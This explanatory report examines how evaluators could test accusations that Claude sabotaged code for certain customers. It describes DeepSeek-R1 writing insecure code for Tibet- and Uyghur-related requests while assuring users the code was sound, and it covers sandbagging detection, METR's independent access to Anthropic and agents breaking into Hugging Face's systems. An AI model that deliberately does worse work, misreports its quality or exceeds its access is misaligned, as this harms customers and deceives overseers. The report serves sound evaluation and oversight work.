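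If the 250 answers are treated as independent, a gap as large as the one for Tibet would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence with 120 descriptions to compare with the baseline, because about six should pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance alone. The better evidence is that the significant results involved subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Because many comparisons produce some false positives, anyone testing Claude should choose the main comparison in advance rather than search dozens of labels for the worst result.

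A language model scored the answers from 1 for exceptionally secure to 5 for critically vulnerable. A human scored 85 of them as a check, and the model identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy. Random scoring errors would usually make a real gap look smaller. If the scorer misjudged 9 per cent of secure answers and 9 per cent of vulnerable ones, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.2. But a scorer that rated code as less secure because it mentioned Tibet could create a gap where none existed, so reviewers should not see the label.

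A bad answer can look like a good one. In one example, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for code to handle PayPal payments and said that the customer was a financial institution based in Tibet. The model wrote secret values directly into the program, read users' data unsafely and produced code that wasn't valid. It then told the user that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". When the request didn't mention Tibet, its answer was secure and ready to use.

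The researchers also asked for a website for a Uyghur community and got an application that looked complete but let anyone open the administrator's page. They repeated the request several times and found severe flaws each time. As a control, they asked for a football fan club's website, and those versions had much milder flaws. Without this comparison, readers could reasonably have blamed the severe flaws on the difficulty of building a whole website in one attempt.

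### Why the DeepSeek result did not establish intent

CrowdStrike said it didn't have enough information to explain the effect. It thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to comply might have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, which could then have affected the code it wrote. Researchers call such a side effect emergent misalignment.

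If that explanation is right, a model can do worse work for particular customers, and assure them that the work is good, without anyone intending it. A controlled test that found worse code under the frontier label would therefore be serious evidence of a fault in Claude, but it would not disprove Arbus's denial.

DeepSeek publishes its model's weights, so CrowdStrike's researchers could run the model themselves, without the filters in DeepSeek's app, and at least rule out interference by DeepSeek's service. The model refused 45 per cent of requests about Falun Gong. The researchers could also read its reasoning, and found cases in which it planned a detailed answer to such a request and then refused to give it. Outsiders can't run Claude themselves, so they can't test the model separately from any software around it.

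### How evaluators look for deliberate underperformance

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One way to detect it comes from psychologists who check whether patients are faking memory loss. On a test of 100 four-choice questions, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. Guessing would lead to a score of 10 or lower less than once in a thousand tests, so a person who scores that badly probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

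*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to do badly. Their scores didn't fall below chance as expected, because the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. In one case described in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose options E and F for nearly 58 per cent of its answers. An evaluator could look for a pattern like this even when the score seems normal.

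Neither method applies directly to a training script, which has no score that corresponds to guessing and no answer positions to count. Another difficulty, identified in *Propensities Please* (2026), is that sandbagging is measured against what a model can really do, which the evaluator may not know. In the paper's experiments, models received questions either plainly or with a note presenting them as part of a dangerous-capability test. A lower score with the note suggests a tendency to hold back, because the score without it shows that the model can do better.

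The three-label experiment relies on the same comparison. Claude's work for the newspaper is the best evidence of what it could have done for a language-model company. Models may behave differently on projects that look like tests, so the projects should look like those of real customers.

### What only people inside Anthropic can check

Even a large and careful experiment would leave the cause uncertain. Suppose Claude did worse under the frontier label and hid this in its reports, while rival models did neither. Deliberate training, interference on Anthropic's servers and a side effect of other training could all produce the same code.

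An investigator with access to Anthropic's systems could test whether the harm came from the model or the surrounding service by running the model without the service. If the harm persisted, the investigator could then search the training records for cases in which Claude had earned a higher reward for worse research code.

METR, the non-profit that had earlier tested Mythos 5.2, has proposed independent investigations of serious incidents involving AI agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The investigators would also establish which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive anyone and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

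METR also suggests ablation tests, in which a developer retrains the model without some of the data and checks whether the behaviour disappears. In Keeper's case, an investigator might leave out material about discrimination and see whether Claude still invented a rule about skin tone. That could show where the rule came from, but it would be expensive. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

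METR already has people in a position to investigate such a claim. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some details, such as training information, are commercially sensitive. Independent evaluators could examine those details and publish their conclusions.

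The new terms give METR more freedom than before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on a report Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it didn't veto or redact any of it. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that under the October arrangement, Anthropic can't block the team's conclusions, though it can still require some redactions.

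The redactions can be extensive. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says they interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times, reviewed internal data and took no payment from the company, although it gave them free use of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster.

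An investigation of sabotage would have the same problem, because records showing how Anthropic limited Fable 5.2's research skills might also help a rival. METR could probably publish a clear conclusion, such as whether it had found rewards for bad code, and say that this conclusion depended on redacted evidence. Readers would then have to trust METR's judgement of material they couldn't see, which is still better than trusting Anthropic alone.

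SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before the October announcement, that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and had no authority that the company couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. SE Gyges compared this with accounting, where having lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be a conflict of interest.

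The criticism matters most if investigators have to force a company to change. To answer a factual question about Claude's training, they mainly need access and the freedom to publish what they find. Their closeness to Anthropic would still make a finding in its favour less persuasive, so a repeatable outside experiment would also be valuable. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar point about the October arrangement, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

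### Inquiries and replications by 5 December

As of 5 December, there was no sign that METR, Anthropic or anyone else had announced an independent inquiry into the sabotage claims. METR's front page listed none that day, but it shows only a selection of METR's work. The page did list a brief investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, so METR has examined another company's agents after they misbehaved.

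No one was known to have replicated the accusers' results. Faisal reported on 28 November that some developers were trying to reproduce the behaviour, but Du's experiment was still the only known controlled test, and it didn't show Claude doing worse work. Kozloski had released only excerpts from the Keeper logs, and no complete session log from any disputed project was public.
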